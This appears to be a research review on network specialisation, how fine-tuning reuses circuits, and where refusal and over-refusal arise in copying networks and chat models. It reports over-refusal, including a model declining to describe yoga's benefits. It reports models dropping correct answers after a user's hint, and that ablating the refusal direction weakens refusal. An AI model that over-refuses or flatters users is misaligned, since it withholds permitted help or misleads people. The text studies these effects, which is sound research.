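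By the time such a network has separated its parts, it has therefore been trained on dense data from the whole region. The separation comes too late to help it learn the same task from sparse data, although it might help with a later task that has the same structure. Separation did help with one unfamiliar condition, noise that Qian and colleagues added to the neurons during testing. Given enough training data, networks with the new penalty withstood this noise better than those with the ordinary penalty. In a network that mixes its inputs, the effects of irrelevant inputs have to cancel out exactly, and noise disturbs this cancellation.

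These results carry over to transformers only loosely, because the heads in a layer all share the same input.

### Networks that do well without selective units

Earlier work on image networks, however, suggests that specialisation does not improve generalisation. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more to one class of images, such as dogs, than to others. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested trained networks, partly by removing single units, and found that networks with more selective units generalised no better, and sometimes worse.

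Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to become selective in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training. They measured it for each unit with

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its preferred class and μ_rest its average response to the others. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then added the average to the loss:

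loss = classification error − α × (average SI)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The results below are for an 18-layer network that classifies small photographs, with 20 seeds per setting.

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at α = 0 |

Further reductions in selectivity did lower accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In another network on an easier dataset, reducing selectivity 20-fold lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

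Selectivity describes what a unit responds to, which is not the same as specialisation, and the classes in Leavitt and Morcos's study are all part of one task. The study is therefore evidence against only one simple version of the claim, that a network generalises better when each unit handles its own category. Leavitt and Morcos note that it covers only image classification.

The network might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty does not cover. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so most of the reduction was real. However, the highest selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

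In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) show how much a test of single units can miss. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two dissimilar tasks. One requires the network to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger.

Saha and colleagues searched for a transformation of the network's state that puts the information for each task into its own block of numbers, with a third block for everything else. They could then set one block to zero, reverse the transformation and let the network continue. Their index is high if removing each task's block harms that task but not the other. They computed it for networks with either softplus or tanh as the nonlinear function.

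| What the experimenters removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by any well-behaved linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network shows no separation between units, but it shows a clear double dissociation between directions. The same may be true of transformers, where two tasks could use different directions, each spread over several heads. Saha and colleagues also found separable directions for grammar and meaning in language models, but they tested them by retrieving similar sentences rather than by removing anything. They did not establish how separation between units or directions affects generalisation, so their result makes the older evidence against specialisation less conclusive without providing evidence for it.

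Later work also suggests that the harm from forced specialisation depends on where and when it happens. Rossigneux and Haroun's competing modules lowered accuracy by 3.04% when they were in the first hidden layer, but raised it by 0.32 percentage points when they were only in the third. Single neurons within a module can still respond to many classes, which may be why competition did much less damage than raising the selectivity of every unit.

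*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that strongly suppressing selectivity from the first epoch harmed an image network more than suppressing it from epoch 5, after an early spike in selectivity had passed. Weaker suppression made little difference at either time. Selective units may therefore help a network to start learning even if the trained network does not need them.

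The effect of selectivity also depends on the kind of generalisation. Leavitt and Morcos used the same penalty in a follow-up, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020). According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural changes to the images. More selectivity could help against attacks that use the network's gradients to find small, harmful changes.

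A further objection is that language models often use the same parts for several tasks. Bruijns and colleagues cite research by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on circuit components that transformers reuse across tasks. Other examples are the large overlap between important heads in BERT-base and the group of copying heads in GPT-2 small that also contains heads for tracking names. So a model can perform several tasks without fully separating them, but these examples don't show that separating them would make it generalise worse, because none included a comparison with a more specialised model trained on the same data.

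### When sharing should help and when separation should

The modular networks of Qian and colleagues had an advantage because the task divided in the same way as the network. Each input made its own contribution, and the test combined familiar contributions in new ways. Modularity should help in such cases, as long as the network already has the right modules or enough data to find them.

The amount of data matters even when the test contains nothing new. Suppose two tasks each need the network to estimate one number, and the ideal values differ by d. Each task has n examples, with noise of variance σ². The expected squared errors are

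separate estimates: σ²/n

one shared estimate: σ²/(2n) + d²/4

Sharing doubles the data, which halves the error from noise, but the shared estimate lies between the two ideal values and so is wrong for both. It does better when

d² < 2σ²/n

If σ² is 1 and d is 0.2, sharing helps when each task has fewer than 50 examples. With 20 examples per task, the error is 0.050 for separate estimates and 0.035 for a shared one. With 200, it is 0.005 for separate estimates and 0.0125 for a shared one. The more the tasks differ, the fewer examples each needs before separate estimates are better. A real network estimates millions of numbers and can share some of them across tasks but not others.

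The BERT-base results on GLUE partly fit this expectation. Each task below has its own measure, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Training examples | One model per task | One model for all tasks | One model, important-head training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 2,490 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| CoLA: is a sentence acceptable English? | 8,551 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

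RTE has the fewest examples and benefits most from sharing. It closely resembles another GLUE task, MNLI, which has 392,702 examples. CoLA has no such related task, and sharing harms it.

MRPC is the exception, as sharing lowered its score by 2.5 points even though it also has little data and a large related task, QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Tasks that seem similar can evidently still interfere with each other. Important-head training recovered about half of the loss on MRPC and most of the loss on CoLA, while RTE kept its full benefit from sharing.

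## Does a small network with separate parts for its tasks refuse more narrowly?

A network refuses narrowly if it refuses the inputs its developers want it to refuse and still answers the rest. Over-refusal means refusing inputs that it should still answer. Suppose the developers of a copying network want it to refuse copy-last questions and keep answering copy-first ones. Three networks might give these (invented) results:

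| Network | Refuses copy-last | Refuses copy-first |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow refusal | 98% | 2% |
| Over-refusal | 98% | 60% |
| Hardly any refusal | 3% | 0% |

The third network never over-refuses, but only because it hardly refuses anything. A low over-refusal rate therefore means little without the refusal rate on the other task.

The copying task has no forbidden word to trigger a refusal, so the network has to infer from the solved examples which questions to refuse.

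### Teaching the copying networks to refuse

After pretraining, Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for three epochs on 20,000 new sequences. In 90% of these, the network had to give the refusal token instead of one task's answers. The other 10% came from the task it had to keep, with the usual answers, to prevent forgetting. Throughout fine-tuning, they measured how often the networks refused new sequences of each kind.

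Networks from both curricula learned to refuse the intended task. After imbalanced pretraining, they rarely refused the kept task at any point and stayed accurate on it. After balanced pretraining, they refused much of the kept task early in fine-tuning, and their accuracy on it fell, then recovered as fine-tuning continued. This happened whichever task they had to refuse. Networks that saw mostly copy-first early in pretraining also rarely refused the kept task, as did those trained on a constant 15:85 mix.

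The choice of curriculum therefore affects the course of fine-tuning more than its outcome. The balanced networks over-refuse a lot if fine-tuning stops early, but much less if it continues. This recovery probably depends on the examples of the kept task in the fine-tuning mix. A developer can't include examples of everything a large language model should keep doing, so over-refusal might persist on the tasks left out.

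Of the balanced seeds, the comparison includes only the 22 that had learned both tasks. This is reasonable, because a network that cannot tell the rules apart can only treat both tasks alike. But these 22 may be unusual. If they learned the general solution later than the imbalanced networks did, they also had less time to consolidate it, which might make them easier to disturb.

### How refusal can spill over

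The difference in over-refusal may come from the vectors at the final colon, which point in almost the same direction under both rules in balanced networks but not in imbalanced ones.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only u, the column of the final matrix that belongs to the refusal token. The refusal score is u · h, where h is the vector at the final colon. Call this vector h_R on an input that the network should refuse and h_K on the matching input that it should answer. At first the network gives refusal almost no probability, so it is badly wrong on the first input and right on the second. Only the first produces a large gradient, and u moves in the direction of h_R. This also raises the refusal score on the kept input. As a share of the rise on the refused input, the side effect is

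spill = (h_R · h_K) / (h_R · h_R)

which equals the cosine similarity if the two vectors have the same length. At a similarity of 0.98, refusal initially rises almost equally on both inputs. For vectors at right angles it is zero.

Once the network starts to refuse kept inputs, those inputs also produce large errors, which push the refusal score back down. But they make up only 10% of the sequences, so a network that could not distinguish the tasks would settle at a refusal probability of 0.9 on every input and refuse both tasks every time. A network with a small difference between the vectors can escape this, but training first has to amplify the difference. That would produce a temporary rise in over-refusal like the one in the balanced networks.

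Bruijns and colleagues found that the similarity declined gradually during fine-tuning in balanced networks but changed little in imbalanced ones. They suggest that developers could monitor this similarity as an early warning of side effects.

The calculation depends on how similar the vectors are, and two tasks could share all their heads and still produce very different vectors. Narrow refusal may therefore require a clear internal signal of which task applies, rather than separate parts for doing the tasks. The number-sequence networks of Chen and colleagues would make a good test, since they were trained on a balanced mix and still contained a clear record of the rule. If ablation showed that the two rules share the same parts, and the networks still learned to refuse only one of them, then narrow refusal would depend on the signal rather than on separate parts.

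### Refusal through the parts that did the task

Bruijns and colleagues propose that refusal builds on the parts that already performed the task, so it spreads to another task that shares those parts. They tested this by patching the fine-tuned networks. For a network that refuses copy-first but answers copy-last normally, they copied one component at a time from a copy-first run into a run with copy-last labels and checked whether the network now refused.

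In balanced networks, the keys of the second layer's attention were enough to trigger refusal, and the input to the feed-forward block had no effect. In imbalanced networks, the keys, the values and the feed-forward input all contributed. These are largely the same components the networks used to choose between the rules before fine-tuning. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that refusal uses the existing circuit and does not come from a change to the readout alone.

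The experiment shows clearly that refusal depends on the old source of information about the rule, but it is weaker evidence about which weights changed. If fine-tuning had left the second layer's attention unchanged and altered only how later steps respond to the information it retrieves, patching the keys would still switch the rule, and the network would still refuse. Copying the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained network one part at a time would show where the change is.

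### Does fine-tuning usually reuse existing circuits?

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also supports the idea that fine-tuning builds on abilities a network already has. The researchers used small transformers with known abilities, some of them compiled directly from a program. They took a network that counted one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. If, for example, the second letter always occurred three more times than the first, the network could keep its old count and add three. They call such an addition a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought the old ability back, and so did a few steps of training on the original data. A refusal learned in this way would leave the ability to copy intact.

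Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to name the contents of one. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that matched the whole model's accuracy even with every other head mean-ablated, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

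| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit of 72 heads retains at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is strong evidence of reuse. But arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Fine-tuning had evidently kept the old circuit and started using about a hundred more heads. If refusal training also starts using more heads, it could disturb other tasks that depend on them.

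*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 small. After three epochs of fine-tuning on a number-comparison task, the circuit resembled the original, and the one attention head that the researchers examined closely still worked the same way.

Fine-tuning can also activate a circuit that its examples never target. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied language models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, compared with at most 8% for random heads. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no such hints. In chat format, it followed hints at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000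 examples. Resetting eight heads identified in Meta's own chat version of the model reversed 54% to 73% of the changes. Part of the increase in hint-following may have occurred because the base model rarely answered correctly in chat format and so had few correct answers to abandon.

A network can't always reuse a circuit on new facts. The networks in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) had learned to combine two facts, such as who sings a song and where that singer was born. After fine-tuning on new facts, they could often use a new fact in the first step and an old one in the second. When the second step required a new fact, they reached the right intermediate answer but failed to complete the second step. Adapting the part of the circuit that handles the second step took much more data or a long period of further training.

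Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report considerable disruption in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and searched for its circuit before and after. The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers, contained 52% of those heads. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, the circuit contained 68% of them.

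The circuits are so large that these percentages need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. A random set of about 265 heads, the size of the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, would include 46% of the original circuit. For the reinforcement-learning circuit, the figure is 51%. The overlap after supervised fine-tuning is therefore barely above chance, either because training replaced the circuit or because the search picks somewhat different heads each time. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would help to tell which. The answer matters here because refusal training on fixed answers is a form of supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from one model and one task.

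### A change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

Work on safety training suggests that refusal can be quite targeted. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial instructions whose safety depends on the combination of task and subject. In everyday terms, designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is safe, but designing a bomb is unsafe. They taught the networks to give one fixed token in response to unsafe combinations and to follow the other instructions as before.

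They then compared the weights of the feed-forward blocks before and after this training. The difference, ΔW, consists of pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. For an input vector a, the change adds

ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

The output directions were nearly at right angles to those that the old weights used. The products σ_i (v_i · a) were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Training had therefore mostly added new processing for unsafe inputs and left the processing of safe ones mostly unchanged. Scaling ΔW down or up before adding it to the old weights changed how the networks treated unsafe inputs and had little effect on safe ones. Llama models gave similar results where the same measurements were possible.

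This is compatible with the idea that refusal takes over the existing circuit, because refusal can depend on old parts for its input and still write its output in a new direction. An input direction can pick out unsafe inputs only if earlier parts of the network already give them different vectors from safe ones. In the balanced copying networks, the two tasks' vectors are almost parallel, so v · a would be nearly the same for both and the change would affect both tasks.

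The study covers only feed-forward blocks, so attention may have changed as well. It also compares methods of safety training rather than networks with different degrees of separation, so it doesn't test whether separation makes refusal narrower.

### The correlation between specialisation and over-refusal

Bruijns and colleagues looked for a direct link in their sweep over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. To measure a network's specialisation, they removed each attention and feed-forward block in turn and added up the differences between the two tasks:

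S = Σ_b | accuracy on copy-first without b − accuracy on copy-last without b |

At the main settings, the second layer's attention contributes about 97 points to this sum in imbalanced networks and 9 points in balanced ones. The researchers compared S with the highest over-refusal rate on either task at any point in fine-tuning.

The correlation between S and over-refusal was −0.70 in two-layer networks and −0.21 in four-layer ones, so more specialised networks tended to over-refuse less. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. A linear fit on S accounts for 49% of the variation in over-refusal with two layers but only 4% with four, so S is little help in predicting how much a particular four-layer run will over-refuse. Specialisation may matter less in the deeper networks, or S may measure it less well because later layers compensate for a missing block.

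The correlations combine runs from all the curricula, and this alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose there are two equally large groups of networks, and the specialised group has higher S and lower over-refusal by d standard deviations each. If S and over-refusal are unrelated within each group, the correlation across both groups is still

r = −d² / (d² + 4)

With d = 3, r is −0.69, nearly the same as for two-layer networks. The curriculum could therefore affect both specialisation and over-refusal without either influencing the other.

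The plot shows all runs, according to Bruijns and colleagues, so networks that never generalised could strengthen the correlation further. A network that cannot tell the rules apart would have low S and high over-refusal for that reason alone, because it has little specialisation between the rules and cannot refuse only one.

A few of the balanced networks had specialised blocks, and these over-refused less. Since all the balanced networks had the same curriculum, this is the best evidence in the sweep that specialisation itself matters. But their other settings differed, and a different learning rate, for example, could change both how a network specialises and how it responds to fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use balanced networks that all generalised and were trained with the same settings but different seeds.

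### Separating the parts without changing the curriculum

Even that comparison would leave specialisation to chance. A proper test would change it directly while keeping the data the same. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suitable method. Each example passes through the whole network as usual, but a mask determines which parts learn from it. In one demonstration, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 trained only the first half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 trained only the second. A penalty also encouraged the network to keep these numbers small. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

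Bruijns and colleagues varied the curriculum and other training settings, but not specialisation by itself. An experiment on the copying networks could do this by training on a balanced mix throughout, with copy-first sequences updating two of the second layer's heads and copy-last sequences updating the other two. A control group would use the same masks but assign sequences to them at random, so that each head learned from half of the data and from both rules. Because few balanced networks generalise at the main settings, the experiment would need a learning rate at which most do. Ablation would have to confirm that the masks had separated the tasks, since all four heads still take part in every prediction. If the first group then over-refused less than the control group, that would show that separation has an effect of its own.

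The closest experiment is about unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six 254-million-parameter language models on the same Wikipedia text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. For a share of training that ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, biology articles updated only these reserved parts, and the model processed some of the other articles without them.

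The distance between a model's internal vectors for biology and for other text increased with the amount of this training, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, none of which used information about which parts were reserved, and compared the models at the same rise in loss on biology.

| Method | How it removes biology | Damage to other text in the most separated models, relative to the ordinary model |
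|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology text | About 1/4 |
| WDR | Moves the weights far from their original values | About 3/4 |
| RMU | Pushes internal vectors for biology text in random directions | About 1/4 |

All three methods also train on other text to preserve the model's performance on it. For WDR, the difference is within the margin of error. RMU did little damage to any of the models, and a model with only 20% of the special training did about as well as the most separated ones.

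This is better evidence than the correlation in the copying networks, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, their training may have changed other properties too. For instance, the models may have learned biology less thoroughly when only a few parts could learn from it, and weak knowledge might be easier to remove. They also trained only one model at each level, and their five seeds repeated only the unlearning, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

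Unlike unlearning, refusal lets the model keep the knowledge and only requires it to stop using that knowledge in its answers, but one of the unlearning results is still relevant to over-refusal. Wybitul and colleagues also tested the models on medicine, chemistry and earth science, subjects close to biology that none of the methods had trained the models to preserve. These subjects resemble the tasks that a developer wants to keep but has no examples of. WGA damaged performance on them about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated ones. With WDR the difference was in the same direction but small, and with RMU there was no clear order.

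## Is refusal in large language models confined to specialised heads?

A chat model may have a thousand heads, far too many for the exhaustive tests used on the copying networks. Researchers studying refusal therefore tend to start with a pattern in the residual stream and then look for the parts of the model that produce it.

### One direction, many contributing parts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

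r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

Each layer and position gives a different r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. When they added it to the residual stream, the models refused harmless instructions too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They and several later studies also found that disrupting this direction, or the parts of the model that produce it, can weaken refusal.

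The direction r could represent harm or danger rather than refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, because harmful and harmless instructions differ in content. The refusal probe for reasoning models had the same problem. According to *Minionese* (2026), later research found families of directions that can control refusal, and separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) considers refusals with other causes, such as incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities.

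Even if one direction controls refusal, many heads may write to it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score each head by

s_h = |o_h · r| / ‖r‖

where o_h is the vector that head h adds to the stream and ‖r‖ is the length of r. This is direct logit attribution with the refusal direction in place of a token's column. Like Michel's importance score, it doesn't show whether a head pushes towards refusal or against it.

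In Llama-2, which has 1,024 heads, a few heads were among the top 50 for all 50 harmful prompts. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas an earlier method had found safety heads mainly in early layers. The score could explain part of this disagreement, because it misses early heads that affect refusal through later ones.

Other results suggest that refusal is more spread out. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, the top ten heads accounted for 45% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of everything written to the refusal direction.

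*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used patching to look for single heads that cause a Llama model to refuse harmless requests. Patching in a head's output from a prompt the model answered changed no more than 3 of the 49 refusals tested, whichever head was used. Steering the model at one late layer cut over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. The residual stream at that layer combines contributions from many heads, which could explain why steering it had a much larger effect than patching any one head. Self-repair could also hide a single head's importance.

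These results make it less likely that one faulty head causes most over-refusal, but a group of heads still could. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) proposes that "hypersensitive safety heads" wrongly connect harmless words with refusal.

### How few parts are enough?

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for a safety circuit by giving every candidate part a switch and training the switches with a penalty that favours small circuits. The resulting circuit contains 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3.03% is 31 heads.

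This is consistent with 67 heads making 80% of the contribution, because removing a small set of heads can stop refusal even when many heads contribute to it. For example, if refusal requires a total score of 8 and 100 heads contribute 0.1 each, removing any 21 of them lowers the total to 7.9, which is enough to stop refusal.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* how many whole attention and feed-forward blocks account for the refusal direction's effect on behaviour. For each of four models, they chose the layer where the direction had the strongest effect, considered only the blocks before it, and discarded the least important of these step by step.

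| Model | Attention blocks kept | Feed-forward blocks kept | Share of earlier parts | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi4-Mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-3.2-Small | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% |

The discarded blocks had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma and Phi but a noticeable effect in Qwen and Mistral, so those two models have more redundancy. When Siu and colleagues repeated the search with random choices between near-equal blocks, a core of 8 to 12 blocks appeared every time.

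Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the direction, although the search kept more feed-forward blocks than attention blocks. It kept between a quarter and a half of the earlier blocks, which is not a small fraction, and each attention block contains many heads. The study shows that refusal depends on some blocks more than others, but not that it is confined to a few heads.

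### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

A model may refuse because it doesn't know the answer or because it should not give it. If each kind of refusal had its own heads, training one should leave the other alone. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared them using 213 sets of four similar requests, such as these requests for a phone number:

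| Reason for refusal | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A character in an invented novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person in the user's building | The building's management office |

The experiments covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and after further training on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, the refusal direction was the average vector for requests the model should refuse minus the average for requests it should answer. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero.

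Some of this similarity may come from how the researchers built the dataset. Their instructions recommended public institutions as harmless targets for both kinds of request, so both directions may partly reflect the difference between a private person and an institution. But adding either direction to the stream also made the models refuse more requests they should have answered. The effect was strong in the further-trained Llama model and weak in the Gemma model.

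Probes gave a less symmetrical result. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate refused from answered requests of one kind, then tested it on both kinds.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge requests | Accuracy on safety requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge requests | 94.7–96.2% | 58.0–63.1% |
| Safety requests | 80.5–86.3% | 81.6–86.1% |

Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies more than knowledge refusal on the mechanism the two share, and that knowledge refusal has more features of its own.

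An invented example shows how strong similarity and uneven transfer can occur together. Suppose answered requests of both kinds have the vector (0, 0), knowledge refusals have (3, 3) and safety refusals have (2, 0). The first number represents refusal in general and the second represents an unfamiliar name. The two refusal directions then have a similarity of 0.71.

A probe trained on safety refusals only needs to check whether the first number exceeds 1, and that test also works for knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals checks whether the sum exceeds 3. Safety refusals have a sum of only 2, so this probe misses them all and scores 50%. The result depends on how far each kind of refusal lies from the answered requests and on how much the two kinds share.

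Son and colleagues then scored individual heads in the three further-trained models. Most heads contributed little to either kind of refusal. Heads that contributed strongly tended to contribute to both, and a smaller group contributed almost entirely to one.

Ablation partly confirmed this. In all three models, removing the five heads that contributed most to the shared direction reduced the signal along it more than removing random heads did. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific part reduced that signal too, and in Llama and Qwen the reduction was larger for knowledge refusals than for safety refusals. In Gemma, however, this removal increased the knowledge-specific signal on safety requests.

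This evidence is weaker than the double dissociations in small networks. Son and colleagues measured the strength of an internal signal, not whether the model still refused. They also picked the heads for their contribution to that signal, so removing those heads should reduce it unless other parts of the model compensate. A double dissociation would also need the reverse result for the safety-specific heads.

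The knowledge-specific signal was close to zero for most of the network and became strong only in the last layers. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. However, the probes already transferred unevenly in early layers, so the model evidently has some information about the reason for refusal long before the last layers.

### The order of refusal training

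Son and colleagues also report how training order affected over-refusal. Some models learned knowledge refusal before safety refusal, and others learned safety refusal first. The table gives the share of safe prompts that each model refused on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution.

| Model | Original | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4% | 15.2% | 74.8% |
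| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 18.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8% | 32.4% | 84.2% |

The order made a large difference, even though both versions used the same two kinds of training. As in the copying networks, what a network learned and when affected how narrowly it refused. But the safety data came from a method designed to reduce over-refusal, so it may simply have had more influence when it came last. Knowledge training alone raised the rate from 26.4% to 59.6% in Llama and from 35.3% to 54.8% in Qwen, which is direct evidence that training one kind of refusal can increase another.

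The probe scores barely reflected any of this. In Llama, a probe trained on safety scored 85.4% on knowledge requests after one order of training and 84.7% after the other. In the copying networks, over-refusal went with similar internal vectors, but here it differed by 60 percentage points between two models whose probes transferred almost equally well, so this measure of shared structure would be a poor predictor of over-refusal.

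### Refusals that begin with the same words

Refusal may lie along one direction partly because refusals so often begin with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model had no working refusal direction, but the first instruction-trained version did.

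When a model learns to begin a refusal with the word r, the gradient on the vector in the last layer is

g = Wp − w_r

where p contains the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, W is the final matrix and w_r is its column for r. Training moves the vector against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pulls towards the same w_r.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter in a set of vectors. For the first words of the refusals, it is

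stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first word)

If all refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half do, it is 2, no matter how varied the other first words are. If the refusals are split equally among 16 first words, it is 16.

The model's internal vectors also varied along only a few directions. On sets of 60 harmful prompts, their differences from the average harmless vector had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The changes that one step of refusal training would cause had a similar stable rank, but the two sets of directions matched only partly, especially in the middle layers.

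Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets compared the first saved version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to disrupt. The questions were harmless, so a concentrated refusal direction can arise without any concept of harm.

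This experiment was controlled but used only one small model, and Labunets doubts that varied wording alone would be a complete defence. It also concerns directions rather than heads. Many heads can write along the same direction, so evidence for a single refusal direction is weak evidence for a few refusal heads.

### Editing a model to refuse one category

The closest test of narrow refusal in large models comes from Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests in one category, such as crime or legal advice, while still answering harmless requests on similar subjects. Their method edits only feed-forward blocks:

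1. For each harmful prompt, run the model once with the start of a refusal and once with the start of an answer.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each output channel of the feed-forward blocks contributes to the difference in what the model predicts next.
3. Select the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.
4. Train two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the selected channels.
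5. Add a multiple of the difference between the copies to the original weights.

The last step is

θ_new = θ_original + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

where θ stands for the weights and α sets the strength of the edit. The result is an ordinary model that needs no extra processing when it runs.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six models on five categories. The edited models refused between 14% and 93% of harmful prompts in the target category and between 0.6% and 12.8% of harmless ones. Adding a general refusal direction while the model ran, a common alternative, led to refusal of 22% to 68% of harmless prompts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include a control that could change all the channels:

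| Category | Harmful refused: original | Selected channels | All channels | Harmless refused: original | Selected channels | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% | 83.6% | 86.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 15.4% |
| Hate | 61.8% | 83.6% | 79.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Health | 12.2% | 51.4% | 49.2% | 1.2% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Sexual | 8.4% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

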